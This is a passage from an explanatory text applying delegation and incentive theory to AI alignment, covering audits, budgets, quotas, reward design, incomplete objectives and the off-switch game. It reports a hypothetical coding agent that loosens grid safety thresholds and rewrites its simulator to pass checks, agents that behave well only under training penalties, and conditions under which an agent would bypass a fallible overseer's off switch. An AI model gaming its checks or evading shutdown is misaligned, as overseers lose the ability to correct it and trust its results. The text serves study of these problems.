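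If the client can't commit, she stops auditing an adviser who always complies. He then starts to deviate, which makes auditing worthwhile again. The only equilibrium has both of them acting at random. An audit that catches a deviation saves her b², so if he deviates with probability q, she is willing to audit only if qb² is at least k. In equilibrium he deviates just often enough to leave her indifferent:

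q = k/b² = 0.01/0.04 = 0.25.

She still audits 10 percent of decisions, because that rate leaves him indifferent too. But he now deviates a quarter of the time, and she misses nine in ten of those deviations. Her loss is 0.01, ten times what it was with commitment.

Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. Surprisingly, a larger fine doesn't reduce deviations. If the client raises the fine from 0.36 to 3.96, she audits only 1 percent of decisions, but the adviser still deviates 25 percent of the time and she still loses 0.01. His rate of deviation depends only on what an audit costs her and what she gains from catching him. Replacing inspections with larger penalties, as Becker proposed, therefore works only if the client can commit to an audit rate in advance.

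Auditing without commitment also works poorly when the bias is small. With b = 0.1, catching a deviation saves the client only 0.01, which is no more than the audit costs, so she does no better than under full discretion. A cap of 0.9 is better for her than either.

A larger reward for catching deviations does help. If the client could keep the fine, catching a deviation would be worth 0.40 to her instead of 0.04. The adviser would then deviate only 2.5 percent of the time, and the client's loss would fall back to 0.001.

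In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the inspection game to two AI systems, a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to challenge the answers. In their equilibrium, too, how often the solver misbehaves depends only on the auditor's rewards, and how often the auditor checks depends only on the solver's rewards. They conclude that the rewards should change during training so that the auditor still has a reason to check once the solver looks reliable.

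They tested this on programming problems with a seven-billion-parameter model, using a program that chose among eight sets of rewards during training. The share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 62 to 29 percent, but it stayed near 60 percent when the rewards were fixed. On a separate benchmark, the solver again submitted less wrong code, but it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems than a model trained with one of the fixed sets. Each figure comes from a single training run.

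Human inspectors have the same problem. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that keeping human checkers vigilant costs more as AI systems make fewer errors. Suppose each check takes an inspector effort worth 0.01, and he earns a bonus only when he finds a deviation. To keep him checking, the bonus must be at least 0.04 if a quarter of the decisions are deviations, but at least 1 if only one in a hundred is.

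### Free choice with verified exceptions

Some principals cannot impose fines but can check every request of a certain kind. Most work on costly verification, beginning with a 1979 paper by Robert Townsend, concerns settings such as lending and taxation, in which the parties can pay each other. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) adds verification to the delegation problem, which rules out such payments. If the cost of verification is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may choose any action up to the threshold. To go further, it must ask for an audit, after which it gets the action the principal herself would choose.

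Rules of this kind are common. Division managers in large companies have a spending limit and can apply for more by documenting the project. Many countries limit their budget deficits but allow exceptions in emergencies, and pension plans often let savers withdraw money early if they can prove a special need.

In the running example, suppose the client sets a threshold of c. An adviser with a bias of 0.2 who asks for an audit gets θ, which is 0.2 less than he wants. He therefore asks only if the threshold is more than 0.2 below what he wants, which happens when θ is above c. When c is below 0.2, he always wants to invest more than the threshold, so without an audit he invests exactly c. Raising the threshold slightly then reduces audit costs at a rate of k, but it increases investment in every lower state, which adds to the client's loss at a rate of c². The two effects balance at c = √k.

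With k = 0.01, the best threshold is therefore 0.1, and the client's loss is 0.0093. She audits 90 percent of decisions because the loss from an unchecked bias of 0.2 is four times the cost of an audit. If an audit cost 0.03, the threshold would be 0.17 and her loss would be 0.0265. She should stop auditing and use the ordinary cap of 0.8 if an audit costs more than about 0.033.

This is far more expensive than random audits backed by a fine, which cost the client 0.001, but it needs less commitment. From a request for an audit, she learns only that the right share is above 0.1. She would lose 0.0675 by guessing instead of checking, so she prefers to pay 0.01 for the audit. She still has to keep her promise to leave the small investments at 0.1, though she would prefer 0.05 on average.

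Audits correct the decisions the principal checks and, as Halac and Yared explain, also discipline agents below the threshold, who can no longer get a high action by pretending that the state is high. When audits are more expensive, the principal may do better to audit only a middle range of states and save the cost of auditing at the top. She then has to let the agent overspend heavily in the highest states, because otherwise an agent in the middle range would avoid the audit by claiming that the state was higher still. She would regret that overspending once it happened, so this rule requires strong commitment. If she can't commit to actions she would later regret, the threshold with an escape clause is the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile at all.

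### Fixing the average of many decisions

When an agent makes many similar decisions, the principal can remove the effect of a constant bias b without inspecting any of them. An agent with this bias behaves as if it earned a commission of 2b per unit of action, so its total commission depends only on the sum of its actions. If the principal fixes that sum, the agent can't increase its commission, and it does best to divide the total exactly as she would.

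Suppose a family asks its adviser to invest the savings of three relatives, who have equal amounts, and requires the shares he invests to average 0.5. The right shares are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. An adviser with a bias of 0.2 would like to invest 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, which is 0.7 more in total than the rule allows. Because his losses are squared, he prefers three equal cuts to one large one, so he invests about 0.17, 0.47 and 0.87, each about 0.03 below the right share. An adviser with a bias of 0.05 or 1 would make the same three investments.

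*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2014) defines its title term as an arrangement under which every type of agent behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences. When the agent's bias is constant, a budget achieves this by fixing the sum of the agent's decisions. Real examples include a bonus pool that a supervisor must divide among staff and a school's requirement that the grades in each class average a B. The principal doesn't need to know the size or direction of the bias. If she thinks it could be arbitrarily large, no other rule gives her a better result with the worst type of agent.

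Her remaining loss comes from the right shares themselves, which won't average exactly 0.5. With N independent decisions, the loss per decision is the variance of their average:

1/(12N).

This assumes that the agent sees all the states before it acts. If the decisions arrive one at a time, the agent has to guess how much of the budget it will need later. With two decisions, the adviser's first investment is halfway between the right share and 0.5, and the second uses the rest of the budget. The loss per decision is then 1/16 instead of 1/24.

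| Number of decisions | Loss per decision, all states seen first | Loss per decision, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.0509 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.0244 |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 0.0043 |

When the agent's bias is 0.2 and it sees all the states before deciding, a budget does better than the best cap on each decision if there are at least three decisions. If the states arrive one by one, there must be at least eight. With a bias of 0.1, there must be at least ten even if the agent sees all the states first. With only one decision, a budget is the same as the principal deciding alone.

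A principal who knows the bias can do better by setting a ceiling on the average than by fixing it. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) shows that such a ceiling can be exactly optimal when the bias is constant. With ten decisions and a bias of 0.1, a ceiling of about 0.54 on the average cuts the loss from 0.0083 to roughly 0.006, because the agent can invest less when the right shares are low.

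### Rankings and quotas

A budget fails if the agent's bias varies. A teacher who must keep the class average at a B can give every student a B, or give half of them A's and the other half C's. To prevent both, the school can fix the whole distribution of grades and let the teacher decide only which student gets which grade.

Frankel shows that this works for any agent that wants higher actions in higher states, provided it sees all the states before acting. The principal draws up a list of actions, and the agent assigns the highest to the highest state, the next to the next, and so on. Neither a lenient nor a harsh teacher has any reason to rank the students falsely. In the running example the best list for N decisions is 1/(N + 1), 2/(N + 1) and so on up to N/(N + 1), and the loss per decision is

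1/(6(N + 1)).

With ten decisions, the loss is 0.0152, nearly twice the loss under a budget. A ranking shows which of two states is higher but not by how much, so two nearly identical students can end up a full grade apart. But ranking protects against a much wider range of biases.

These rankings are a form of *quota*, a rule that fixes how often the agent may make each choice. Jackson and Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that, with enough independent decisions, quotas can bring several parties with private information close to an efficient outcome without payments. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) works out how many decisions are enough. In their example, a regulator limits the share of a doctor's patients who may receive opioids, because the doctor tends to overprescribe. If the regulator knows what share of such patients need the drug, a doctor with 100 patients will on average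 treat at most five of them wrongly.

The error rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes four times as many patients. It also grows quickly with the number of possible cases. If patients fall into five groups that need different treatments, instead of two, the guarantee for 100 patients weakens from five errors to 40. Guaranteeing an error rate of 5 percent again would take 6,400 patients.

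The reason is that one mismatch can set off what Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies". Suppose a curve requires one A, one B, one C and one D, but the four students have earned a B, a C and two D's. The teacher could give one of the D students the A and grade everyone else correctly. But a teacher who wants better students to get better grades will raise three students' grades by one step each, so three grades are wrong instead of one. However, these guarantees count every wrong decision equally, whatever its size. A principal with squared losses would prefer the three small errors, as the teacher does.

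### When the principal misjudges the average

Budgets and quotas work only if the principal knows roughly how the states are distributed. Suppose she requires an average of 0.5 when the right shares average 0.6. Each decision will be about 0.1 too low, however many there are, and she will lose 0.01 per decision, as much as she would lose by giving full discretion to an agent with a bias of 0.1. With many decisions, a budget in effect replaces the agent's bias with the principal's error about the average, so it helps only if her error is smaller than the bias.

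More decisions don't help if the states move together. A market crash lowers the right share for every client at once, and a badly designed software release can make most of the week's flaws serious. If such common causes account for half the variance of the state, a budget leaves a loss of at least 1/24, or 0.0417, per decision. Full discretion loses slightly less than this when the agent's bias is 0.2.

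The principal can't solve this problem by asking the agent. If she permits a range of averages, the agent will choose the end it prefers. She could promise to use its reports on some of the decisions only to estimate the average, but then it would distort those reports to get a looser quota on the rest. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that without payments, no rule, however it links the decisions, can reliably produce the principal's choices for every distribution near her estimate, unless the agent already wants what she wants. But a small mistake does limited damage. If the regulator's quota understates the need for opioids by one percentage point, a doctor with many patients treats fewer than 2 percent of them wrongly.

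Inspection can give the principal an average right action that she can't get from the agent's reports. Suppose an agent with an unknown bias makes 1,000 decisions, and each audit adds 0.01 to the principal's loss. She audits a random 91 decisions and sets the budget to match the average right action in that sample. Her total loss, including the audits, is about 0.0017 per decision. She needs no fine and no prior knowledge of the average. She also has no temptation to skip the audits, because she uses the results even when the agent has done nothing wrong.

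### Decisions of unequal importance

An agent under a budget can also shift its bias towards the decisions it cares about most. Suppose an adviser invests for two clients, one with nine times the savings of the other, and both he and the principal weight the two decisions accordingly. He is biased towards investing a share of each client's savings that is 0.2 too high, but he has to keep the simple average of the two shares at 0.5, which is the correct average in this case. He will invest 0.16 too much for the wealthier client and 0.16 too little for the other, so the budget removes only a fifth of his bias on the decision that matters most.

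For a constant bias, the principal can fix the weighted average instead, counting the large client nine times, which makes both investments exactly right. Rankings are harder to repair, because if one decision is twice as important as another, Frankel's rule has to use three actions and randomization. When the agent ranks the state for the more important decision lower, a coin toss picks the low or the middle action for that decision, and the less important decision gets the high action.

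All this requires the principal to know how important each decision is. A developer can count the lines a coding agent changes in each repair, but often only the agent knows which repair touches a critical component. An agent that controls the number of decisions can get around a budget more simply by adding trivial repairs to lower its average.

### Long relationships and withdrawing authority

A sufficiently patient principal can also do without a formal commitment if she deals with agents repeatedly, as in Alonso and Matouschek's model, where she faces one agent after another. In the running example with b = 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, the client could gain 0.01 by overruling an adviser who invests less than the cap. If later advisers then stopped trusting her and gave only vague advice, her loss on each later decision would rise from 0.0087 to 0.0308. She is better off keeping her word if each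 decision matters to her at least 31 percent as much as the one before. With a bias of 0.2, the figure is 56 percent. Concern for future decisions can also make a promise to audit credible, but only if later agents can see whether the principal carries out her audits.

The principal can also make the agent's future freedom depend on its record. In *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination*, Martellini and Menzio (2023) study a firm that is biased against applicants from one group. A labour authority wants the firm to hire any applicant from that group whose quality is above 0, but only the firm can see the quality. If the bias makes each applicant from the group worth 0.2 less to the firm, then without regulation it hires only those whose quality is above 0.2.

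Under the best rule, each hire from the group gives the firm more freedom in future and each rejection gives it less. If that difference in freedom is worth 0.15 to the firm, it will hire any applicant from the group whose quality is above 0.05. A firm that keeps hiring from the group can expect to control hiring for longer and faces less pressure over each decision. A firm that keeps rejecting these applicants faces growing pressure, until the authority takes over hiring permanently and accepts everyone from the group, whatever their quality.

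Martellini and Menzio prove that this takeover is certain to happen eventually, even though the firm responds to the rule as the authority intended. The authority can't distinguish a run of poor applicants from a run of biased rejections, so it has to punish both, and every firm eventually has a long enough run of bad luck. The takeover hurts both sides, since the authority then hires without knowing anything about quality. The authority would prefer to give the firm another chance, but if the firm expected that, the threat of a takeover would no longer deter it from biased rejections.

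A quota would avoid the permanent takeover, but the firm would have to hire a fixed number of applicants even when they were weak. Martellini and Menzio argue that quotas are too strict when both sides care about quality and neither is very patient. Earlier models by Guo and Hörner and by Lipnowski and Ramos allow only two levels of quality. In those models, too, an agent with a good record can end up with the most favourable treatment permanently.

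A developer could treat a coding agent in the same way, narrowing its permissions after large repairs and widening them after small ones. The threat would influence only an agent that cared about its future permissions, and a blameless agent could lose its authority after a run of serious flaws. If the developer can audit, she can use the record as a reason to inspect rather than to punish. Checking whether the last ten flaws really called for large repairs would cost her 0.1, at 0.01 per flaw.

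## Correcting the agent's incentives with rewards

Under a cap or an audit, the agent still wants a higher action than the principal does. The principal can instead change what the agent gains from each action. A constant bias b acts like a private commission of 2b per unit of action, so charging the agent 2b per unit cancels it.

### A charge that cancels the bias

With the charge, the agent's payoff becomes

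−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba,

which is highest at a = θ in every state. For an adviser with a bias of 0.1, the charge is 0.2 per unit. When the right share is 0.4, he now invests 0.4 instead of 0.5. The client doesn't need to know the right share or check his reasoning. She only has to see how much he invested, and her loss falls to zero.

To set the right charge, she has to know his bias. If she misjudges it by e, his investment is off by e in every state and she loses e². For example, if she charges this adviser 0.3 per unit, he invests 0.05 too little and she loses 0.0025. She can tolerate fairly large mistakes, though. The charge beats full discretion as long as it is above zero and below twice the right level, and it beats the best cap if her estimate of the bias is within about 0.093 of the truth.

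When the developer is unsure of the agent's bias, she should set the charge for the average bias, and her expected loss is then the variance of the bias. If the bias is 0 or 0.3 with equal probability, she loses 0.0225, compared with 0.0296 under the best common cap. But a charge doesn't protect her against an extreme bias. The coding agent, for example, has a bias of 0.1 with 99 percent probability and a bias of 5 otherwise. The best flat charge gives an expected loss of 0.24, while a cap alone reduces it to 0.011. Combining a charge of 0.2 per unit, which corrects the likely bias, with a cap of 0.91, which limits the harm from the extreme one, reduces the loss to 0.0028.

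If the agent's bias varies with the state, the principal needs to vary the charge for each additional unit of action. Suppose the agent always wants to do 20 percent too much, a bias of 0.2θ. A total charge of 0.2a² makes it choose θ, because each additional unit costs more than the last. The same method works for any known pattern of bias, as long as the agent's preferred action rises with the state.

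### Why principals seldom pay people this way

A client can rarely charge her adviser for investing more, so she would usually have to pay him for investing less. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, work out whether such payments are worth it for the principal. Their principal can promise payments but cannot make the agent pay her, and each unit she pays lowers her payoff by one and raises his by one.

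The cheapest way to make the adviser fully honest is to pay him 2b(1 − θ), where b is his bias and θ is the right share. With a bias of 0.1, he receives 0.2 when the right share is 0 and nothing when it is 1. The average payment is b, or 0.1, which is more than the 0.083 the client would lose by ignoring him and ten times the 0.01 she would lose by giving him full discretion.

Krishna and Morgan prove that full alignment is feasible but never optimal, whatever the exact shape of the payoffs. An adviser can claim the state is higher than it is, so any payment for honesty in the high states raises what the client must pay in all the states below them. Suppose she stops paying him to distinguish between right shares above 0.9 and invests 0.95 whenever he reports one. The lost precision lowers her average payoff by less than 0.0001, but her average payment falls from 0.1 to about 0.088.

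If she can't commit to following a rule when she invests, her best contract pays for exact advice only when the right share is below 0.2. Above that, she relies on free, vague advice. Her total loss, including the payments, is 0.0247, compared with 0.0308 from free advice alone. Full discretion would still be better, and remains so until the bias reaches about 0.244.

A client who can commit to both payments and investments does only slightly better than one who just caps the adviser's choices. She pays him to moderate his choices in the lowest states, lets him choose freely in the middle and caps his choice at 0.9. Her loss is b² − 1.5b³, or 0.0085, compared with 0.0087 under the cap alone.

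An agent's freedom to refuse the job has a similar effect. Suppose the client may charge the adviser, but he accepts only if he ends up as well off as he would be under full discretion. If she uses the charge to make him invest the right share, she must pay him an average of 0.01 to make up for investments he likes less, which is what full discretion would have cost her. She does better with half the charge, because he then invests 0.05 too much, which costs her 0.0025, and she compensates him with another 0.0025.

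### When rewards are free

A developer who trains an AI system faces neither obstacle. The reward is a number in a training program, so a charge of 0.2 per unit is no more expensive for the developer than a charge of 0.02. The system also can't turn the job down. Bergemann and colleagues therefore assume that rewards to AI agents are free and unbounded, and under that assumption the bias-cancelling charge is the best policy. Under the same assumption, a second AI system can set the charge, or a developer can link the rewards of several agents. Measuring the action may still be expensive, and very large penalties can make training less effective, as the experiment with rare audits showed.

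But a training reward works differently from the charge in the economic model, which is added to the adviser's preferences without changing them. The adviser who pays 0.2 per unit still wants to invest too much, and he will do so as soon as the charge ends. Training changes the AI system itself, making highly rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. Developers usually stop giving the system rewards once they deploy it.

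Suppose a developer trains a coding agent with a penalty on the size of its repairs until they are all the right size. The training may have permanently removed the agent's bias towards large repairs, which no payment to an adviser could do. But the agent may still prefer large repairs and make small ones only where it expects a penalty, or it may have learned to make small repairs only to the kinds of flaw it met in training. These three agents would behave identically during training, and which one the developer gets depends on how the training generalises.

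Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then use rewards to modify it in complicated ways, so nobody can infer its preferences from the reward function. The b in the formula must be the finished system's bias. A developer can estimate this bias by testing the system on flaws with known solutions. If the repairs are still too large by e, she can raise the charge by 2e and train again. The correction will hold only for work that resembles those test cases.

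Like a cap, the charge applies only to what the principal can measure, so an agent charged by the line can pack the same change into fewer lines.

### When part of the work goes unmeasured

The classic analysis of this problem, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991), starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, reasoning and writing, which the tests did not measure. The paper shows when such pay leads to this neglect.

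Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test measures exactly, and t₂ into reasoning, which nobody can measure. Her cost of effort is

½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 1.5(t₁ + t₂).

The third term means that work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. The last means that she enjoys some teaching for its own sake. If the school pays her a bonus of α per unit of basic skills on top of her salary, she does best to choose

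t₁ = 1 + (4/3)α and t₂ = 1 − (2/3)α.

Without a bonus, she puts one unit of effort into each task. A bonus of 0.75 doubles her effort on basic skills and halves her effort on reasoning.

Each extra unit of basic skills therefore displaces half a unit of reasoning. If basic skills are worth 1 per unit to the school and reasoning is worth v, the best bonus is what a unit of basic skills is worth minus what it displaces:

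α = 1 − v/2.

If only basic skills mattered, the best bonus would be 1. If reasoning is worth as much as basic skills, the best bonus is 0.5, and a bonus of 1 would leave the school and the teacher together no better off than a plain salary. If reasoning is worth twice as much as basic skills, the best bonus is zero. These results hold even though the test measures basic skills perfectly. If the test were noisy and the teacher disliked risk, the best bonus would be even smaller.

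The result reverses when the tasks help each other. If work on basic skills made reasoning easier to teach, the third term would be −½t₁t₂ and the best bonus would be 1 + v/2. To decide whether to weaken a reward, a developer therefore has to find out whether the measured work crowds out the unmeasured work or supports it.

When a measured task and an unmeasured one draw on the same attention and are equally tiring, any bonus for the measured task takes all the attention away from the unmeasured one. A fixed wage is then best if the unmeasured task is essential. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. Courtesy and attention to detail matter a great deal in someone's home and are hard to write into a contract. Commercial builders work to more standard specifications, and their contracts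 often include such rewards.

A coding agent with limited computation is in the teacher's position if its reward counts the tests its code passes but ignores whether anyone can maintain the code. A weaker reward for passing tests may then produce better software. However, a plain salary works for the teacher only because she teaches some reasoning unprompted. Similarly, weakening the agent's reward helps only if earlier training has already given it some tendency to write maintainable code. Otherwise, the developer gets code that passes fewer tests and is no easier to maintain.

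Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak incentives. Neither worker then has a reason to neglect one kind of task for the other.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, can't describe all that they foresee and can't prove all of it in court. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons but differ from contracts in what fills the gaps.

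Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box he carries across a room, and someone has left a vase in the way. His contract doesn't mention vases, but he walks around the vase anyway. A court would read a duty of reasonable care into the contract, and his colleagues would think badly of him if he broke the vase. Law and social norms supply terms that neither party wrote down. A robot rewarded only for the boxes it carries has no such terms, so it will knock over the vase if that saves time.

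Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should try to build AI systems that fill gaps in incomplete instructions as people do, by using the surrounding law and customs. Language models have since learned a great deal about both from text, so a current model could probably infer that the firm wants the vase intact. But a human worker also has a reason to protect the vase, because he cares about it, his job or his reputation. An AI system's ability to identify the implied terms is of little use if its reward favors ignoring them.

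### Leaving out something the principal values

An agent with a constant bias shares the principal's whole goal and adds something to it, so under full discretion its harm is limited to b². An agent whose objective omits part of her goal can do far more damage. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), and Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), attributes it to incomplete objectives and shared resources.

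In their model, a person values several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The agent's objective includes only some of these features and never changes. All the features draw on limited resources, so beyond some point the agent can get more of one only by giving up another. An agent that keeps optimising will then push every omitted feature towards its lowest possible level. The person's loss has no limit if her utility falls without limit as a feature runs out. This can happen when the last units of each feature are by far the most valuable.

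For example, suppose a city has one unit of land to divide between housing, x, and parks, y, and the residents' utility is ln x + ln y. The planning system's objective includes only housing.

| Housing | Parks | System's objective, ln x | Residents' utility, ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.61 | −1.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.22 | −1.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −4.62 |
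| 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

At first the system helps the residents, because the city has too little housing. Past the halfway point it harms them, and the last steps harm them most while barely improving the system's own objective. The residents could not have predicted this from the early results.

The size of the harm depends on how quickly a feature's value rises as it becomes scarce. If utility were √x + √y, having no parks would cause only a limited loss, lowering the residents' utility from 1.41 to 1. If it were x + y, housing would replace parks perfectly and the omission would do no harm. The theorem is therefore a reason to worry about omitting features that have no substitute, such as clean air or human life, but not about every omission.

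Hadfield-Menell's thesis identifies two theoretical remedies. One is to revise the objective as the results come in, for instance by adding parks to it once housing has reached 0.5. The other is to penalize changes to anything left out of the objective. If the city starts with 0.2 housing, 0.5 parks and 0.3 unused land, a system that must leave the parks alone builds housing on the unused land and stops at the best division. This second remedy requires the designer to measure the features she forgot to value, but she doesn't have to know what they are worth.

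### Objectives that judge only outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on shared resources. They study objectives that depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it. In their model, a designer fixes such an objective in advance, and a highly capable agent then learns how the world works and maximizes the objective.

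One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on few outages and on passing periodic safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and it rewrites the simulator so that the software still passes. A random or incompetent agent would be very unlikely to do either. The designer can fix this loophole once she knows about it, but there may be far too many for her to find them all beforehand.

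Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of an agent that acts without knowing anything about the world or the designer's wishes, and so is useless but mostly harmless. The lower baseline is the value of a capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary objective. They take this value to be much lower because few of the outcomes such an agent could bring about would suit people.

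They then prove a lower limit on how much information about the designer's wishes an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe. In a simplified version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. The required number of bits is at least

D/p,

where p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and is roughly the number of bits needed to single one out. The designer has to divide by p because most of the safe outcomes she might name will turn out to be impossible. She needs a long list of alternatives, and a smaller p makes it longer.

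Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, p is one in a million, and the designer wants a safe result at least 90 percent of the time. D is then about 8.5 bits, and the objective must contain at least 8.5 million bits about her wishes, which is only about a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive, because describing one outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D measures only the information needed to narrow the possibilities down to a safe outcome, which is much less than the information needed to describe an outcome completely. The requirement becomes prohibitive if safe outcomes are extremely rare or p is extremely small, and the theorem doesn't establish that either is true of the real world.

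The most questionable assumption is that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Under this assumption, a designer who says she dislikes blackouts in Boston tells the agent nothing about blackouts in Chicago. A second theorem relaxes this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information required can stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. People's values probably have more structure than this. The text used to train a language model also contains a great deal of information about what people want, all of which counts towards the required amount.

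Their third theorem concerns a less capable agent. If the best uninformed strategies sometimes differ in value, then for any amount of information, however small, some objective containing only that much does better than the uninformed baseline when optimised to the right degree. The method is to reward the agent for scoring well but penalise it for straying from those strategies. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour during training, or stop training early. The city example shows why this can work, because a system that could convert at most 0.3 of the land to housing would stop exactly where the residents wanted. But the theorem proves only that a good stopping point exists, not where it is or that the gain will be large.

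None of these theorems covers objectives based on the actions themselves, such as rewards for imitating what a person would do. They also don't cover an objective that the designer keeps correcting while the agent works, an approach that Marklund and colleagues consider a promising solution.

### Stating preferences or showing them

How much people can convey about their wishes is partly an empirical question. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people do better to describe their preferences to an AI system or to let it infer them from past choices. It introduces the problem with a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and may end up with a non-refundable ticket and an extremely long layover.

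They recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the participant's 13 choices, and another received the written instructions. Both then predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs. Participants had a reason to write good instructions because the agents' choices could determine their bonus.

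The agent given the participant's past choices predicted 74 percent of the new ones correctly, and the agent given the instructions predicted 71 percent. The difference is statistically clear but small. An agent given no information about the participant predicted 65 percent correctly, so the past choices added nine percentage points and the instructions added six. A standard economic model fitted to each participant's choices predicted 75 percent correctly, about the same as the agent given past choices.

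The participants' instructions seem to have been the weak point. Ellis and Huang also had Claude write a description of each participant's preferences from the 13 choices, and an agent that received only this description reached 73 percent. A written description can therefore convey nearly all the useful information in the choices, but most participants didn't write one that did. Their instructions were also shorter, averaging 239 characters compared with 1,546 for Claude's descriptions.

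Just two answers to the harder questions, or two to questions designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory, were as useful as the average participant's instructions. Two yes-or-no answers contain at most two bits of information, but people's attitudes to risk follow a few common patterns, so one answer helps to predict others. In this narrow setting, at least, preferences are very different from the unrelated values in the first theorem of Marklund and colleagues. The setting also leaves out the harder problem of side effects, such as knocking over a vase, because the agent can only pick one of two lotteries.

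Results varied widely around these averages. Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants and instructions for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. The advantage of choices was greatest among people whose decisions departed most often from standard theory, perhaps because their preferences are harder to put into words.

When an agent has both kinds of information and they conflict, it is unclear which it should follow. Claude followed the written instructions in 67 percent of such cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which otherwise produced similar results, did so in 49 percent. Leaving the decision to users may not help. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which of the two agents should act for them, only 56 percent of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A developer could choose the agent for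 each user by holding back a few of that user's choices and checking which agent predicts them better.

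## Keeping the power to stop the agent

A principal can leave a decision to the agent and still keep the power to switch the agent off. This protects her only if the agent doesn't disable the off switch, and almost any goal gives it a reason to do so. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In the models so far, the agent has known the state and the principal has known what she wants. Here the agent also lacks information, because it is unsure what the principal wants. That uncertainty can give it a reason to let her switch it off.

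### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this with a robot that can disable its own off switch. Suppose a coding agent is considering whether to remove an old feature from a product. The developer knows whether she still needs the feature, but the agent doesn't. Removing it is worth U to her, which is positive if the feature is clutter and negative if she needs it. The agent has three options:

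- act at once, bypassing the developer, which is worth U;
- shut itself down, which is worth 0;
- wait, which means announcing its plan and letting her either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent wants only what the developer wants, and she judges correctly. She allows the removal if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth either U or 0, whichever is larger. In no case is that less than the agent would get by acting or by shutting down, so waiting can't be worse on average either. It beats acting by the harm she prevents,

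Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0],

and it beats shutting down by the benefit she lets through,

Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0].

Both amounts are above zero whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, so even an agent that is almost sure the developer wants the feature removed gains something by waiting.

Suppose the removal is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 8 − 2 = 6 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the developer allows the removal if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

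A switch that stopped removals at random would give the agent no such reason to wait. If it stopped one removal in five, waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The agent gains from the developer's switch because it learns from her decision whether the removal is good.

This differs from the veto in delegation models, where the person holding the veto knows less than the agent about whether the proposal is good.

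### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the developer makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the removal is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10(1 − ε) − 0.2 × 10ε = 8 − 10ε.

This falls to 6 at ε = 0.2. If her error rate is higher than that, an agent that fully shares her goal will bypass her. When the stakes are equal, the agent defers only if she is wrong less often than it would be acting alone. For example, an agent that is 99 percent sure it is right defers only if she errs less than 1 percent of the time.

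An overcautious supervisor gives this agent a reason to evade her. If she errs only by stopping good removals, the agent bypasses her once she stops more than a quarter of them. If she errs only by allowing bad ones, waiting is never worse for the agent than acting, even if she approves everything. A careless supervisor therefore gives the agent no reason to evade her, but she also provides no protection.

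Whether the agent defers depends on the stakes as well as its confidence. Suppose the agent believes a removal has a 99 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 1 percent chance of being worth −500. It then defers to the developer as long as the developer errs no more than about a third of the time.

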